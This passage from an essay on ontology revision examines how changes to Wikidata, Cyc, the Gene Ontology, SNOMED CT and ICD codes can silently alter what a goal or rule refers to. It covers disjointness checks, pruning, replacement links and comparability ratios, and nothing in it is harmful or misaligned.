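Errors like this are easier to find if editors have declared which classes are disjoint, meaning that nothing can belong to both. Doğan and Patel-Schneider collected 7,027 pairs declared disjoint and looked for classes that were subclasses of both members of a pair. In August 2024 only 51 of the pairs had such subclasses, but those 51 accounted for 86,042 violations among classes and nearly 10 million among instances, counting some more than once. The worst pair was "abstract entity" and "concrete object",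 with 47,623 classes under both.

Most of these violations followed from others, because when a class is wrongly placed under both members of a disjoint pair, all its subclasses are too. Doğan and Patel-Schneider therefore looked for "culprits", classes that fall under both members of a pair although none of the classes directly above them does. They found 14,480. "Bow" was one, because editors had put it under both "gun" and "draft weapon", and fixing it would probably fix the 26 classes below it.

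Nearly three quarters of the culprits came from a single mistake about "gene". Editors had used that class for both a sequence of bases, which is information, and the physical molecule in a cell. Doğan and Patel-Schneider write that these should be separate concepts, but they propose to fix the mistake by removing the links that make genes abstract. They had not yet made this change when they published, because it would have interfered with the rest of their study.

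They did repair a similar class, "biological sequence", which had caused about 50,000 violations. They kept the abstract meaning and removed the physical one, citing another ontology that treats such sequences as data. Both decisions are reasonable, but the disjointness check didn't determine them, because removing either link would have cleared the violation. The choice matters a great deal to the owner of a goal. If the goal is to preserve every gene of a rare plant, the physical meaning requires storing seeds in a freezer, but under the abstract meaning it's enough to store the sequences on a hard disk.

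Lakes raise the same problem in Wikidata. Editors had put "lake" under "natural object" and "artificial lake" under "lake", but "artificial lake" also falls under "artificial object", and nothing can be both natural and artificial. Cyc's builders could have stated that lakes are natural by default and made an exception for reservoirs. Wikidata's subclass links don't allow exceptions, so Doğan and Patel-Schneider suggest two alternatives. Editors could create a class of natural lakes and make that class, rather than "lake", a subclass of "natural object", or they could decide that artificial lakes are not lakes. With the second option, a goal to keep every lake clean would no longer cover reservoirs.

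Sometimes the declaration of disjointness is itself wrong. Editors had divided vehicles into land vehicles, watercraft, aircraft and spacecraft and treated these categories as disjoint, which left no proper place for seaplanes.

The totals don't measure how much of Wikidata is wrong, since the method can find a conflict only where someone has declared two classes disjoint. The method is more useful for finding repairs. Doğan and Patel-Schneider estimate that at most 3,728 separate mistakes account for all the culprits, few enough for a small group to examine by hand. They had dealt with most of the pairs that had only a few violations and left those with many for later. New mistakes will keep appearing, because Wikidata doesn't enforce disjointness and warns editors of a conflict only if they have installed a special plugin.

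### "No person is harmed"

Suppose a hospital gives this goal to a program that manages its equipment. The hospital rents infusion pumps from a small company, and some of the pumps have started giving patients the wrong dose. The program can keep the pumps or cancel the contract, which would cost the company a lot of money.

The hospital could have one microtheory for medicine, where persons are human beings and harm is bodily injury, and another for contracts, where companies are persons too and harm is financial loss. If the goal belongs to the medical microtheory, the program should cancel the contract, because a bad dose could injure a patient. If it belongs to the contract microtheory, the program should keep the pumps, because cancelling would harm the company. If the program has to satisfy the goal in both senses, neither option is acceptable.

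Lifting can preserve whichever meaning the goal had at the start. If the goal is moved from medicine to contracts with its conditions written out, it becomes "no person who is a human being suffers a harm that is a bodily injury", which allows the program to cancel the contract. But lifting doesn't help the hospital decide where the goal originally belonged. The manager who wrote it may have been thinking about patients, or copied it from a policy that the hospital's lawyers drafted.

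Under one shared scheme there is no microtheory to choose, so the program uses whatever "person" currently includes. Suppose an editor who works on company law makes "company" a subclass of "person". Wikidata's editors have declared "person" and "organization" disjoint, and a company is an organisation, so the conflict would appear in the next report. Someone could then remove the new link, which would restore the medical meaning, or withdraw the declaration, which would keep companies in "person". They could also split "person" into "human being" and "legal person", but then the hospital would have to say which one it meant, as the farmer did with adults and fry.

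The shared scheme therefore has the advantage of exposing the conflict, whereas Cyc could keep both meanings indefinitely without anyone having to compare them. However, Wikidata's editors would resolve the conflict for their own reasons, probably without knowing about the hospital's goal. Until they did, the program would protect companies as well as patients.

Splitting the concept might not settle every case either. "Turkmen tribes" was a culprit for this pair because editors had put it under both "person" and "organization". Taken literally, the link to "person" makes each tribe one person, however many members it has. Removing that link would correct the count, but it wouldn't give a program a way to decide whether taking a tribe's grazing land harms a person if nobody is physically hurt. That depends on what the person who wrote the goal meant by harm.

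## Setting the scope: growth, missed end dates and pruning

Settling an ambiguity usually makes an ontology bigger. An editor who splits "person" into "human being" and "legal person" has one more concept to define and maintain. The builders of Cyc kept conflicting assumptions apart in microtheories, and by 2010 they had more than 20,000 of them. Eventually someone has to decide what to leave out, and that decision also affects goals, because words like "all" and "half" in a goal often refer to whatever the ontology contains at the time.

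Cyc's builders never drew a boundary around common sense, and it is hard to see where they could have. The Gene Ontology's editors let it grow for about two decades before they enforced a boundary and retired thousands of terms.

### Cyc's ten-year plan

In 1984 Lenat expected Cyc to take about two person-centuries of work, or 20 people for ten years. The team would choose about 400 articles, as different from each other as possible, from a one-volume encyclopedia, and enter what each one stated and what a reader had to know already to understand it. Between 1988 and 1993 a bigger team would add some 30,000 more articles, mostly by copying the entry for a similar article and editing it. From the mid-1990s Cyc would contain enough knowledge to learn by reading.

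The team could judge how close it was to finishing by how many new frames each article needed. The early articles each needed dozens, but the team expected to need only about one new frame for every ten articles after the first few thousand.

A lot of the work turned out to be encoding what the articles left unsaid. One of the first articles was about coke, the fuel. It explained that heating coal without air produces coke, which blast furnaces use to extract metal from ore. It didn't explain why anyone would make coke, because readers already know that people run an industrial process when the output is worth more than the input. Encoding that fact requires some account of worth, which requires further facts. The team expected these chains to end quickly, in basic facts about motives, economics and everyday physics.

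By 1990 the builders had reversed their priorities and were mainly entering what encyclopedias leave out. This work had no clear end point, because nobody has a list of everything encyclopedias omit. The number of new frames per article also stopped being a useful measure once articles were no longer the unit of work.

Even so, Lenat and Guha argued that year that the project might finish in another five years. Cyc then had about 50,000 concepts and a million assertions, which its builders estimated to be 0.1 percent of common sense. They thought Cyc would need between 10 and 50 percent before it could learn for itself. If these percentages are taken literally, Cyc needed at least 100 million assertions, and the team had produced one million in six years.

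Lenat's targets for Cyc kept changing. In 1991 he expected reading to become easier than entry by hand at about 10 million facts. In his 1995 review, he described the original aim as a million axioms, which Cyc had by then, and wrote that it was reaching "closure". He hoped for learning and language understanding within the next ten years. In 2001 he predicted that Cyc would have 100 million assertions by 2007 and would then know as many things as a typical person. These thresholds differ by up to a factor of a hundred, though they were not all for the same ability.

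Lenat finally called Cyc more or less finished in 2016. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), he gave "the doneness of Cyc" as one reason for a move into business. He said most of what remained to add belonged to particular fields such as finance or cancer medicine.

According to *Obituary for Cyc*, Cyc took ten times the labour originally planned and produced 30 million assertions, less than a third of the number Lenat had predicted for 2007. The plans of the 1980s don't support Stephen Wolfram's recollection, in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, that people at the start expected the work to take a few thousand person-years. That estimate would put the labour actually used roughly in line with the plan.

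### No test for common sense

The number of assertions in Cyc couldn't show how much of common sense it covered. Lenat gave the example of occupations, of which Cyc included about a thousand. The builders could have entered nearly a million rules such as "surgeons are rarely masons", one for each ordered pair. Instead they entered one general rule, that two occupations are largely unconnected unless one is a kind of the other, plus about a thousand rules such as "surgeons are doctors". This expressed the same knowledge with about a thousandth of the entries. Lenat therefore called the exact count a red herring. That is fair, but it also means that 30 million assertions don't necessarily contain thirty times as much knowledge as one million.

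Counting concepts has a similar weakness. The computer scientist Alan Kay multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 concepts each and got 900,000, and other estimates that Lenat collected were also near a million. The builders could use such a figure to judge how many concepts to expect, but not to identify which ones were missing.

The builders tested Cyc article by article. They wrote questions that someone who had read the article should be able to answer, and when Cyc got one wrong they added a fact or a method of reasoning. The test for the whole project was whether Cyc had begun to learn by itself, which would mean the knowledge base was big enough. If Cyc failed, the builders couldn't tell whether it needed more knowledge or whether more knowledge would never be enough, so Lenat could always reasonably conclude that it needed more.

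Scope is much easier to set for a particular use. The Cleveland Clinic wanted to find patients for clinical studies, and its doctors would type requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (an opening that surgeons make in the sac around the heart). According to MIT Technology Review, this required adding information to Cyc, even though Lenat considered the general part done. The clinic could check the answers against records its doctors had read, and stop adding concepts when the answers were good enough.

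The owner of a goal can't tell what a missing fact means without knowing what the knowledge base is supposed to cover. Suppose a household program has the goal of buying nothing that would poison anyone in the home, and its knowledge base doesn't mention that lilies are poisonous to cats. If the stated scope includes every common plant that is dangerous to pets, whoever maintains the knowledge base is at fault when the program buys lilies. If the stated scope is only some common sense, the program's owner has no grounds for assuming that an unlisted plant is safe.

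The builders of Wolfram|Alpha, Wolfram's own question-answering system, wanted systematic tables of the properties of millions of species rather than scattered facts about animals. Some gaps are easier to spot in a table like this than in a collection of common-sense statements, because a species with no recorded lifespan leaves an empty cell.

### Failure or experiment

Liu judges Cyc against Lenat's goal of building a machine that would go on to teach itself. Lenat repeatedly predicted that this was close, but it never happened. Liu also found that Cyc had never performed on public benchmarks, that few researchers outside the company used it, and that its known commercial uses resembled services available from ordinary software companies.

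Gary Marcus, who has long argued for combining neural networks with explicit logic, wrote in 2023 that Cyc was neither a success nor a failure but an experiment that "never fully gelled". He thinks every young AI researcher should know what it tried to do. He quotes Ken Forbus of Northwestern University, who credits Cyc with first showing that symbolic reasoning could cover a significant part of common sense. Marcus was writing an obituary of Lenat, with whom he had drafted nearly 40,000 words on the lessons of Cyc. But Forbus's group has used Cyc's representations for decades, which is evidence that Cyc had some value outside the company.

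Wolfram calls Cyc a "magnificent experiment" that, if nothing else, showed the need for more than logic. He had a rival system and never got to try Cyc, although Lenat promised him access several times.

Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) make the case for trying again in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, which grew out of a workshop of more than 50 researchers. Forbus is a co-author, so his support and theirs are not independent. They acknowledge that AI has made great progress on many of Cyc's intended uses, largely through neural networks, automated agents and simpler collections of facts. But they still want a body of knowledge that people can inspect and verify, divided into modules that an engineer could install as easily as a software library. They would judge it partly by whether it improves performance on a set of tasks and partly by whether people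 other than its creators adopt it. Both tests can be applied to one module at a time, so a module could fail without anyone having to decide whether the whole body of common-sense knowledge was complete.

None of these defenders claims that Cyc achieved Lenat's original aim. Liu's verdict is right about that aim, and the others mainly argue that the attempt was worth studying. The project continued after Lenat died in 2023. Liu reports that commercial work has funded it since 2016, and in July 2025 Chaudhri and colleagues described it as ongoing.

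### Pruning the Gene Ontology

The Gene Ontology had a narrower subject from the start, but it also grew quickly. Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology*, counted 16,139 terms in February 2004 and 40,810 in January 2015. Most of the growth came from requests by curators, who read papers and write the annotations. They asked for a new term whenever they couldn't find one that fitted an experimental result.

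Requests that were each reasonable could still add up to a nuisance. Biologists complained that when they looked up what a list of genes had in common, they got many nearly identical terms. From about 2020, the consortium put more effort into reviewing whole branches from the top down. Most of the terms it retired between November 2022 and July 2025 were for biological processes (2,600) or molecular functions (1,483). Only 90 were for parts of cells, and that section grew slightly.

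Processes lost the most because the consortium was enforcing a rule about what a process is. According to *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*, a term counts as a process only if it describes a "genetically encoded biological module or program", meaning a set of steps, such as copying DNA, that an organism's genes equip it to carry out for a specific purpose. A chemical change does not qualify just because it happens in a cell, and if a single molecule can bring it about, it belongs under molecular functions.

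The editors used this rule to retire *DNA methylation on cytosine*, the attachment of a small chemical group to one of the four bases of DNA. The ontology already had a molecular function for this enzyme activity. Curators moved many of the affected genes to a more informative process, in which methylation helps pack a stretch of DNA tightly.

The consortium gives five common reasons for retiring a term, with examples. It retired *negative regulation of necrotic cell death* because the term described the result of interfering with a cell. If more cells die from injury after researchers disable a gene, that doesn't show that the gene's job is to prevent such deaths, because the effect may be indirect. The consortium retired *histone H2A acetylation* because it was really a molecular function. Histones are the proteins that DNA winds around, and acetylation attaches a small chemical group to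 them.

Other terms were too elaborate. *Histone H4 acetylation involved in response to DNA damage stimulus* combined a reaction and its circumstances in one concept. The consortium now represents such combinations with GO-CAMs, models that link several annotations by cause and effect. Cyc's builders had similarly avoided a separate concept for liquid nitrogen.

The last two reasons are about chemical detail. The editors removed terms for steps inside a reaction, such as *formation of peptidyl-cystine persulfide by sulphur transfer from free cysteine*. They also removed terms that distinguished chemicals more finely than any known enzyme does, or that named chemicals with no role in living things. Their example is *4,4′-diapophytoene desaturase (4,4′-diapolycopene-forming)*. Aligning the ontology with two outside catalogues of enzymes and reactions led the editors to retire more than a thousand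 terms in the branch for enzyme activities.

A retired term may still describe something real. Cells still attach acetyl groups to histone H2A, and biologists can have good reason to care about it, but the editors decided that the ontology should not record this as a process.

### The same facts, a different score

Suppose that in 2004 a research institute had wanted curators to use half of the Gene Ontology's terms in describing human genes. It could have written the target as 50 percent or as 8,070 terms, which were then the same. Tomczak and colleagues found that the number of terms in use for human genes rose from 2,972 in 2004 to 11,403 in 2015. The ontology also grew, so the share of its terms in use rose only from 18 to 28 percent. The institute would have met the target of 8,070 terms but missed the target of 50 percent.

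The institute would have done even worse if its goal had been to use every term. The number of terms that curators had not used for human genes rose from 13,167 in 2004 to 29,407 in 2015. It would have been an odd goal anyway, because the ontology also covers plants and bacteria.

Pruning has the opposite effect on a share. If a database uses *u* of the *N* terms in an ontology, and the editors then add *a* terms and retire *r*, of which the database was using *k*, its share changes from

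*u* / *N* to (*u* − *k*) / (*N* + *a* − *r*).

The Gene Ontology had *N* = 43,311 terms in November 2022, and by July 2025 it had added *a* = 768 and retired *r* = 4,173. A hypothetical database that used 12,000 of the original terms would start at 27.7 percent, short of a 30 percent target. If none of its terms were retired, its share would rise to 30.1 percent and it would meet the target without anyone doing any work. If it lost terms at the same rate as the whole ontology, it would lose about 1,156 and its share would fall to 27.2 percent. Its share would rise as long as it lost fewer than about 943 terms. If the target were instead 12,000 terms, the database would miss it as soon as it lost one term without replacing it.

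A goal about "all" terms is the most sensitive to changes in the ontology. If the database's staff want to check every definition and the only unchecked ones belong to terms that are then retired, the goal is met without further checking. If a single new term is added, the goal is unmet until the staff check its definition.

Goals of this kind have a practical use in DNA screening. The US government has issued requirements for screening sequences that help a microbe cause disease in people, and the consortium suggests that the Gene Ontology's terms for interactions between microbes and their hosts can help find such sequences. A screening company might use a program that flags every gene under *symbiont-mediated perturbation of host process*. The consortium reorganised this part of the ontology during the same three years. If an editor moved a dangerous gene's only relevant annotation out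 of that branch, the program would stop flagging the gene while still reporting that it had flagged everything on its list. There is no report of this happening. The company could reduce the risk by also keeping a list of known dangerous genes and checking that the program still flags them.

### What a scope rule has to settle

The Gene Ontology's rule is useful because an editor can apply it to one term at a time. Editors may disagree about whether DNA methylation is a program with its own purpose, but their disagreement is limited to that term. Asking whether something is common sense helps an editor much less, since almost any fact about daily life would qualify.

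A rule also needs to specify where excluded material goes and what level of detail to include. An editor who removes a reaction from the processes can look for it among the molecular functions, where users can often find it under another name. "Genetically encoded program" doesn't set a level of detail by itself, because any program has smaller steps, so the consortium needed further reasons for removing parts of reactions.

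It's harder to say when the ontology is complete. The consortium says that requests for new terms are becoming less frequent because the ontology is reasonably complete in most areas of biology. This is much like the sign that Cyc's builders had hoped to see in 1985. However, requests depend on what people study, and few people ask for terms to describe a gene that nobody has studied. Tomczak and colleagues found that in 2015, leaving out annotations made only by software, 16 percent of human protein-coding genes had 58 percent of the annotations, and a third of the genes had none. Coverage has since improved, and the consortium's reviewed set now includes 84 percent of human protein-coding genes, but a slowdown in requests is still weak evidence that the ontology has the terms needed to describe the rest.

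Pruning takes the maintainers a lot of work. When the consortium retired a group of terms about proteins that bind to modified histones, curators had to review more than 2,000 annotations by hand. They look for a replacement term whenever they can, but can only do so for the consortium's own annotations. Laboratories that used a retired term in their private programs have to find and repair those programs themselves.

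Sometimes the replacement for a pruned term is still incomplete. By July 2025 the consortium had 907 GO-CAMs for human biology, covering 1,606 gene products. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, so a researcher who relied on one of the elaborate histone terms may find that no model yet covers the gene they study.

Other users want what the rule excludes. A company looking for an enzyme to break down an artificial pollutant is interested in chemicals that play no part in living things. A heart surgeon who wants fewer cells to die after an operation may not care whether a gene belongs to a natural program for preventing those deaths, as long as changing its activity saves cells. The concept *negative regulation of necrotic cell death* suited the surgeon's goal but was a poor fit for an ontology of what genes are for.

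## Recording a revision so that old statements can be traced

A laboratory whose program still uses a retired Gene Ontology term needs to know what happened to the term and what, if anything, to use instead. It can find out only if the editors kept a record. The record has to distinguish kinds of change, because they affect goals differently. The table shows seven kinds, with imaginary examples from the farmer's pond.

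| Change | Example | Effect on a goal that uses the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The trade body adds "lamprey" under "fish" | A goal about all fish now includes lampreys |
| Rename | "Frog" becomes "anuran" | None, unless the goal refers to the concept by name |
| Redefine | "Fish" now means only fish over 5 cm long | The goal still has a definite value, but its meaning is different |
| Move | "Eel" moves from "fish" to "animal" | A goal about eels is unaffected, but a goal about fish no longer counts them |
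| Merge | "Frog" and "toad" become one concept | A goal about frogs now counts toads |
| Split | "Fish" becomes "adult fish" and "fry" | The goal is ambiguous |
| Retire | The trade body drops "frog" | The goal is undefined |

An undefined goal can make a rule stop firing or fire too often, depending on how the rule is written. The amiodarone reminder stopped appearing because it looked for a code that new patients no longer had. Wright and colleagues describe the opposite failure at the same hospital, in a reminder that suggested aspirin or a similar drug for heart patients who weren't already taking one. An outside service that classified drugs broke down and began reporting that this class was empty, so the software treated every heart patient as untreated. The reminder appeared 94,343 times in 19 days, instead of the expected 24,751, and doctors complained almost immediately. The cause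 was a database fault, but retiring the class would have had the same effect.

### Permanent identifiers and dated releases

Most large ontologies give each concept a number that has no meaning of its own, so editors can rename the concept without breaking references to it. *SPHN strategy to unravel the semantic drift between versions of standard terminologies* (Unni, Touré and colleagues, 2024) lists three conventions that users of a well-run ontology can normally rely on: a number belongs to one concept for the life of the ontology, editors never reuse it for another meaning, and they never delete it. When editors no longer want people to use a concept, they mark it as retired. Someone who finds a retired number in an old patient record can still look up what it meant. If the number had been deleted, they could not tell it from a typing error.

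Some American code systems for drugs and hospital billing reuse old codes. The maintainers of the vocabulary that Ostropolets and colleagues studied handle this by giving each meaning its own identifier and period of validity, according to *OHDSI Standardized Vocabularies*.

Users also need to know what a concept meant on a given date. SNOMED International's *Versioning* explains that each release of SNOMED CT, currently monthly, includes a file with every version of every component ever published. Anyone who records the release and the concept's number can look up the definition they relied on.

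The Gene Ontology's editors used to merge redundant terms, which made the old term's number a second number for the surviving term. According to *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*, they stopped in 2022 and now retire the old term and add a "replaced_by" tag that points to the new one. Because the old term keeps its own entry, a program can detect that a term in its goal has been retired and follow the tag automatically. The ontology's file format also has a weaker tag, "consider", for a possible replacement that a person should check first.

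The retired terms for binding to modified histones, which had more than 2,000 annotations, show why checking takes so much work. The editors had added more specific terms for "writers", "readers" and "erasers". A protein that binds to a methylated histone could be an eraser, which removes the methyl group, or a reader, which recognises the group and brings other molecules to it. The old term covered both, so a curator couldn't choose the right new term from the annotation alone.

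Records that people keep by hand can also have gaps. At the hospital that Wright and colleagues studied, staff who edited a rule had to enter the change and the reason for it in a separate database. Reminders to test two-year-olds for lead dropped off abruptly and stopped in 2009, then resumed in 2011, but the database showed no change to the rule since 2006. The software also kept an automatic log, but a fault in it made the sequence of edits impossible to reconstruct. The investigators restored old backup tapes and found that someone had added conditions about sex and smoking to the rule, apparently by accident, without specifying any values, so no child could meet them. The investigators estimated that 176,708 reminders failed to appear.

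### How SNOMED CT records the certainty of a replacement

When SNOMED CT's editors retire a concept, they usually record a reason and a link, called a historical association, to one or more active concepts. SNOMED International's *Draft Editorial Guidance* explains what each type of link means and what users should do about it.

The strongest link from a retired concept to its replacement is *same as*, which is used for exact duplicates. Anything true of one concept is true of the other, so software can substitute the new one automatically. But based on figures in *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework* (Lee, Minshall and Lau, 2026), duplicates make up only 27 percent of the retired concepts that have a recorded reason, and ambiguous concepts make up another 23 percent.

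Editors link an ambiguous concept to each of its possible meanings with *possibly equivalent to*, and someone then has to decide which one the doctor meant. For example, "unilateral mastalgia", or pain in one breast, has links to "pain of left breast" and "pain of right breast". Choosing "left" adds a fact that the old record didn't contain, so the draft guidance isn't quite right that users can recode every such record without adding or losing meaning. A goal about these patients can refer to pain in the left *or* right breast without choosing between them, but it would then include patients with pain in both.

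*Partially equivalent to* is for a concept that combined several conditions, such as a disease with a complication. The user must record all the linked concepts, so a goal should join them with "and". A programmer who treated this link like the previous one would turn a rule for patients with both conditions into a rule for patients with either.

The remaining links are approximate. *Replaced by* points to a concept that is close enough for many purposes but not equivalent. The draft guidance gives the example of an imaging procedure that almost always uses a contrast dye, where the replacement's name mentions the dye but the old name didn't. A hospital that wanted to limit its patients' exposure to dye would therefore count a few old procedures that used none. *Possibly replaced by* lists several inexact candidates, for instance when biologists discover that one supposed organism is really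 two. *Alternative* is looser still, and usually points to something broader, such as a generic drug in place of a brand. Some retired concepts have no link, because nobody can determine what they meant or because they are now out of scope.

These categories avoid the false precision of Cyc's certainty factors, but programs can still misinterpret them. SNOMED International's *Changes to Components*, based on the January 2026 editorial guide, lets editors list only one target for an ambiguous concept if the other meaning has little clinical use. A program that counts targets might then treat the concept as unambiguous.

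Combining a chain of links into one can also overstate how closely the concepts match. Suppose concept A is the same as B, and editors later replace B with C. Under SNOMED International's *SAME_AS*, A is then *replaced by* C, which sensibly keeps the weaker of the two links. SNOMED International's *REPLACED_BY* is less cautious. If A is replaced by B, and B is possibly equivalent to C or D, then A becomes *possibly equivalent to* C or D. By the draft guidance's definition, this means one of them exactly fits every old record of A, even though the first step was only approximate. *Possibly replaced by* would be more accurate. Similarly, two *replaced by* links in a row become a single *replaced by*, so the label doesn't show how far the meaning may have moved.

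### Using the links to repair a search

SNOMED International's *History Supplements* gives a worked example of a search for patients referred to any service. The search covered the active concept "referral to radiology service" but missed 738,090 patient records that used its retired duplicate, "refer to radiology department". The search found them all once the *same as* links were added.

SNOMED International recommends different sets of links for different purposes. For clinical decision support, including automatic reminders, it suggests using only exact links. Research and audit can add ambiguous concepts and close replacements, and a search whose results someone will review can use every link. The advice for reminders assumes that false alarms are worse than omissions. This is reasonable for a minor reminder, which doctors would learn to ignore if it were often wrong, but for an alert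 about a dangerous allergy, the hospital might prefer to include patients whose old records are ambiguous.

Software doesn't always preserve these distinctions. *A Validation Tool (VaPCE) for Postcoordinated SNOMED CT Expressions* describes a program that finds retired codes and offers the user an "equivalent" active concept. The program uses both *same as* and *replaced by* links, although *replaced by* is for concepts that are not equivalent. In the paper's example, the retired concept is "unfamiliar environment", classified as an environment. The suggested replacement has the same name but is classified as a clinical finding, which is an observation about a patient rather than a kind of place.

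No published study seems to have measured how often these links lead to the right repair in a clinical rule. The radiology example shows that the links can recover a very large number of records, but it involves an exact duplicate, which is the easiest case.

### A language for describing changes

Even a complete record is of limited use if people can't follow it. Hegde, Vendetti and colleagues (2025), in *A change language for ontologies and knowledge graphs*, surveyed users and developers of biomedical ontologies before and during a 2023 workshop. Of the respondents, 82 percent considered it very important to understand changes in the ontologies they used, but only 8 percent were satisfied with the current ways of viewing those changes. People interested in such a workshop probably care more about the subject than most users do, but that alone wouldn't explain such low satisfaction.

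One reason to record a revision is that the usual tools compare two versions statement by statement. If a trade body moved eels from "fish" to "animal", the tool would list "eel is a kind of fish" as deleted and "eel is a kind of animal" as added, possibly pages apart. The reader would have to work out that these were one change.

Hegde and colleagues designed the Knowledge Graph Change Language to describe changes at the level people think about them. Its commands are in a restricted form of English that software can also read. For example, one command renames "hand" to "manus", and another changes the stomach from a kind of digestive system to a part of it. Editors can use the commands to report changes already made, and users can request new ones with them. A program called Ontobot carries out the requests, but a curator has to approve the result before it goes into the ontology.

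A program could search each release's list of changes for the concepts in its goal, ignore a new name, and stop to ask someone when a concept is retired. A command that changes the definition of "kidney" would be harder to handle, because it contains the new wording but a person has to judge whether that wording clarifies the old meaning or replaces it.

### Why belief revision theory doesn't solve the problem

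Logicians already have a standard theory of how a rational agent should change its mind, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson set out in *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985). In this theory, an agent's beliefs are a set *K* of sentences in a fixed formal language, together with everything those sentences imply. When the agent learns a new sentence *p*, it revises *K* in two steps:

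*K* \* *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*

To add a new belief *p* to its set of beliefs *K*, an agent first gives up enough beliefs that *K* no longer implies "not *p*". This operation is written ÷, and the agent should give up no more than it has to. It then adds *p* and everything that follows from *p* together with the remaining beliefs.

Suppose the farmer's program stores three statements: all eels are fish, there are eels in the pond, and the pond held 110 fish on Monday. Twenty of the 110 were eels, but the program stored only the total. After the trade body moves eels out of "fish", the program adds the statement that no eel is a fish. This contradicts the first two statements taken together, so the program removes "all eels are fish", even though it was true in the old sense of "fish". The program keeps the count of 110 because it doesn't conflict with the new statement, but the count is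 false in the new sense, in which the pond held only 90 fish.

The theory records a decision about a word as if it were a discovery about eels. If the old meaning has the symbol fish₁ and the new one has fish₂, the program doesn't have to retract anything, because all eels are fish₁, no eel is a fish₂, and Monday's count was of fish₁. Ontology editors achieve the same result when they retire a concept and create a new one with a new number.

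A split raises a different problem, because a sentence about fry can't be expressed in a language that has no word for "fry". One could start with a larger language that includes both the old and the new concepts, and add a sentence to connect them, such as "every fish is either an adult or a fry". The theory would then work, but someone has to supply the connecting sentence, as SNOMED CT's editors do with their links. Even then, the program couldn't determine whether the farmer wanted 100 adults or 100 fish of any age, because what the farmer wanted isn't a belief about the pond.

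### The same number with a new meaning

The most dangerous change is to redefine a concept without changing its number. A program that checks for retired concepts won't detect the change and will have no link to follow.

SNOMED International's policy is that a concept's number permanently keeps the meaning given by the concept's full name, even if editors improve its logical definition. Ceusters and Mullin (2019), in *Expanding Evolutionary Terminology Auditing with Historic Formal and Linguistic Intensions*, checked whether this held across 34 versions of SNOMED CT from 2002 to 2018. They wrote a program to filter out harmless rewording, then examined a random sample of 200 concepts whose name changes the program couldn't explain and the editors hadn't documented. Fifteen had clearly shifted in meaning. The rate for SNOMED CT as a whole can't be read from this sample, because it included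 only concepts that were already suspicious.

In one of the fifteen, "number of previous abortions" became "number of previous induced termination of pregnancy". Doctors also use "abortion" for a miscarriage, so the old number could include miscarriages, which the new one excludes. Suppose a clinic has a rule to offer extra care to any woman with two or more previous abortions, to reach women who have had repeated miscarriages. After the change, the rule would still run but would start to miss those women.

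The simplest way to detect such changes is to compare names. Unni and colleagues did this for three code systems that Swiss hospitals use. In an international classification of drugs, they found that the code C07FB02 meant "metoprolol and other antihypertensives" in 2016 but only "metoprolol and felodipine" in 2017. A researcher who used this code to find patients on felodipine would also get older records of patients on other combinations. Unni and colleagues therefore included the year in each identifier, and declared codes from different years equivalent only if their names were identical. Comparing names produces false alarms, as when "gemtuzumab" became "gemtuzumab ozogamicin", a fuller name for the same drug. It can also miss changes. A code for "other infections" keeps its name but becomes narrower whenever editors create a separate code for one of the infections it used to cover.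 The method also requires knowing which version a record used, which hospitals often have to infer from the date.

Another method is to compare a concept's position in the hierarchy over time. Ceusters and Mullin found that only 15 percent of concepts had kept exactly the same set of broader concepts throughout. Flagging every change would therefore be useless, so they looked for suspicious patterns. In one case, the editors retired "septicemia" as a duplicate, and "bacterial sepsis", which had been under it, lost its connection to seven broader concepts, including "infection of bloodstream". A hospital rule for all bloodstream infections would have stopped covering bacterial sepsis, even though neither concept's name had changed. Ceusters and Mullin examined 100 concepts with this pattern and judged that 91 were missing at least one broader concept.

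A third method is to compare the records that people label with the code before and after a release. Ceusters and Mullin had no patient data to try it on. The results could be hard to interpret, because the patients may have changed as well as the code. In the abortion example, the average number recorded would probably fall if doctors followed the new name. As long as they kept entering miscarriages out of habit, the average would stay the same and the clinic's rule would keep working.

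## Translating a goal by hand when concepts do not match one to one

Records from before and after a revision usually describe different people, so a difference between them could come from the people or from the codes. US statisticians avoided this problem when they moved the country's death statistics from the ninth to the tenth revision of the ICD in 1999. They classified deaths from a single year, 1996, under both revisions, a method called double coding. Because the deaths were the same, any difference in the totals had to come from the revision or from the way people applied it.

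Officials could use the results to translate a target stated as a number of deaths by multiplying it by a factor. When hospitals and clinics switched to ICD-10 codes in 2015, the government gave them mapping tables, which are much harder to use for translating a target.

### The same death under two sets of rules

A doctor can list several conditions on a death certificate. The ICD's rules then select one as the underlying cause, the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading to death. Suppose a man dies of pneumonia soon after a stroke, and the doctor enters pneumonia as the cause and the stroke as a contributing condition. Under ICD-9, this would normally count as a pneumonia death. Under ICD-10, it counts as a stroke death, because ICD-10 treats pneumonia as an obvious consequence of many more conditions than ICD-9 did, including stroke.

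Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, measured the effect of such changes on 1,852,671 death certificates, 80 percent of the US total for 1996. For each cause they calculated a comparability ratio:

*C* = (deaths assigned to the cause under ICD-10) / (deaths assigned to it under ICD-9)

For Alzheimer's disease, this ratio is 29,707 / 19,121, or about 1.55. The table gives some of the other ratios and the main reason for each.

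| Cause of death | Ratio | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.6982 | More conditions take precedence over pneumonia |
| Falls | 0.8409 | An unexplained fracture no longer counts as a fall |
| Heart disease | 0.9858 | Cardiac arrest now counts as too vague if the certificate lists anything else |
| Septicemia (blood poisoning) | 1.1949 | It takes precedence over pneumonia, and now includes septic shock |
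| Kidney disease | 1.2320 | It now includes end-stage renal disease |
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.5536 | Any mention of Alzheimer's now counts, without a definite diagnosis |

The count for influenza and pneumonia fell by 30 percent under the new revision, even though pneumonia is the same disease in both revisions and a table pairing the old codes with the new ones would look exact. A target depends on the rules for applying a concept as well as on the concept itself.

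### A target met without saving a life

The US recorded 91,871 deaths from influenza and pneumonia in 1998, the last year of ICD-9, and 63,686 in 1999, the first under ICD-10. If the government had promised in 1998 to reduce these deaths by 25 percent, to 68,903, it would have met the target within a year by a margin of more than 5,000 deaths.

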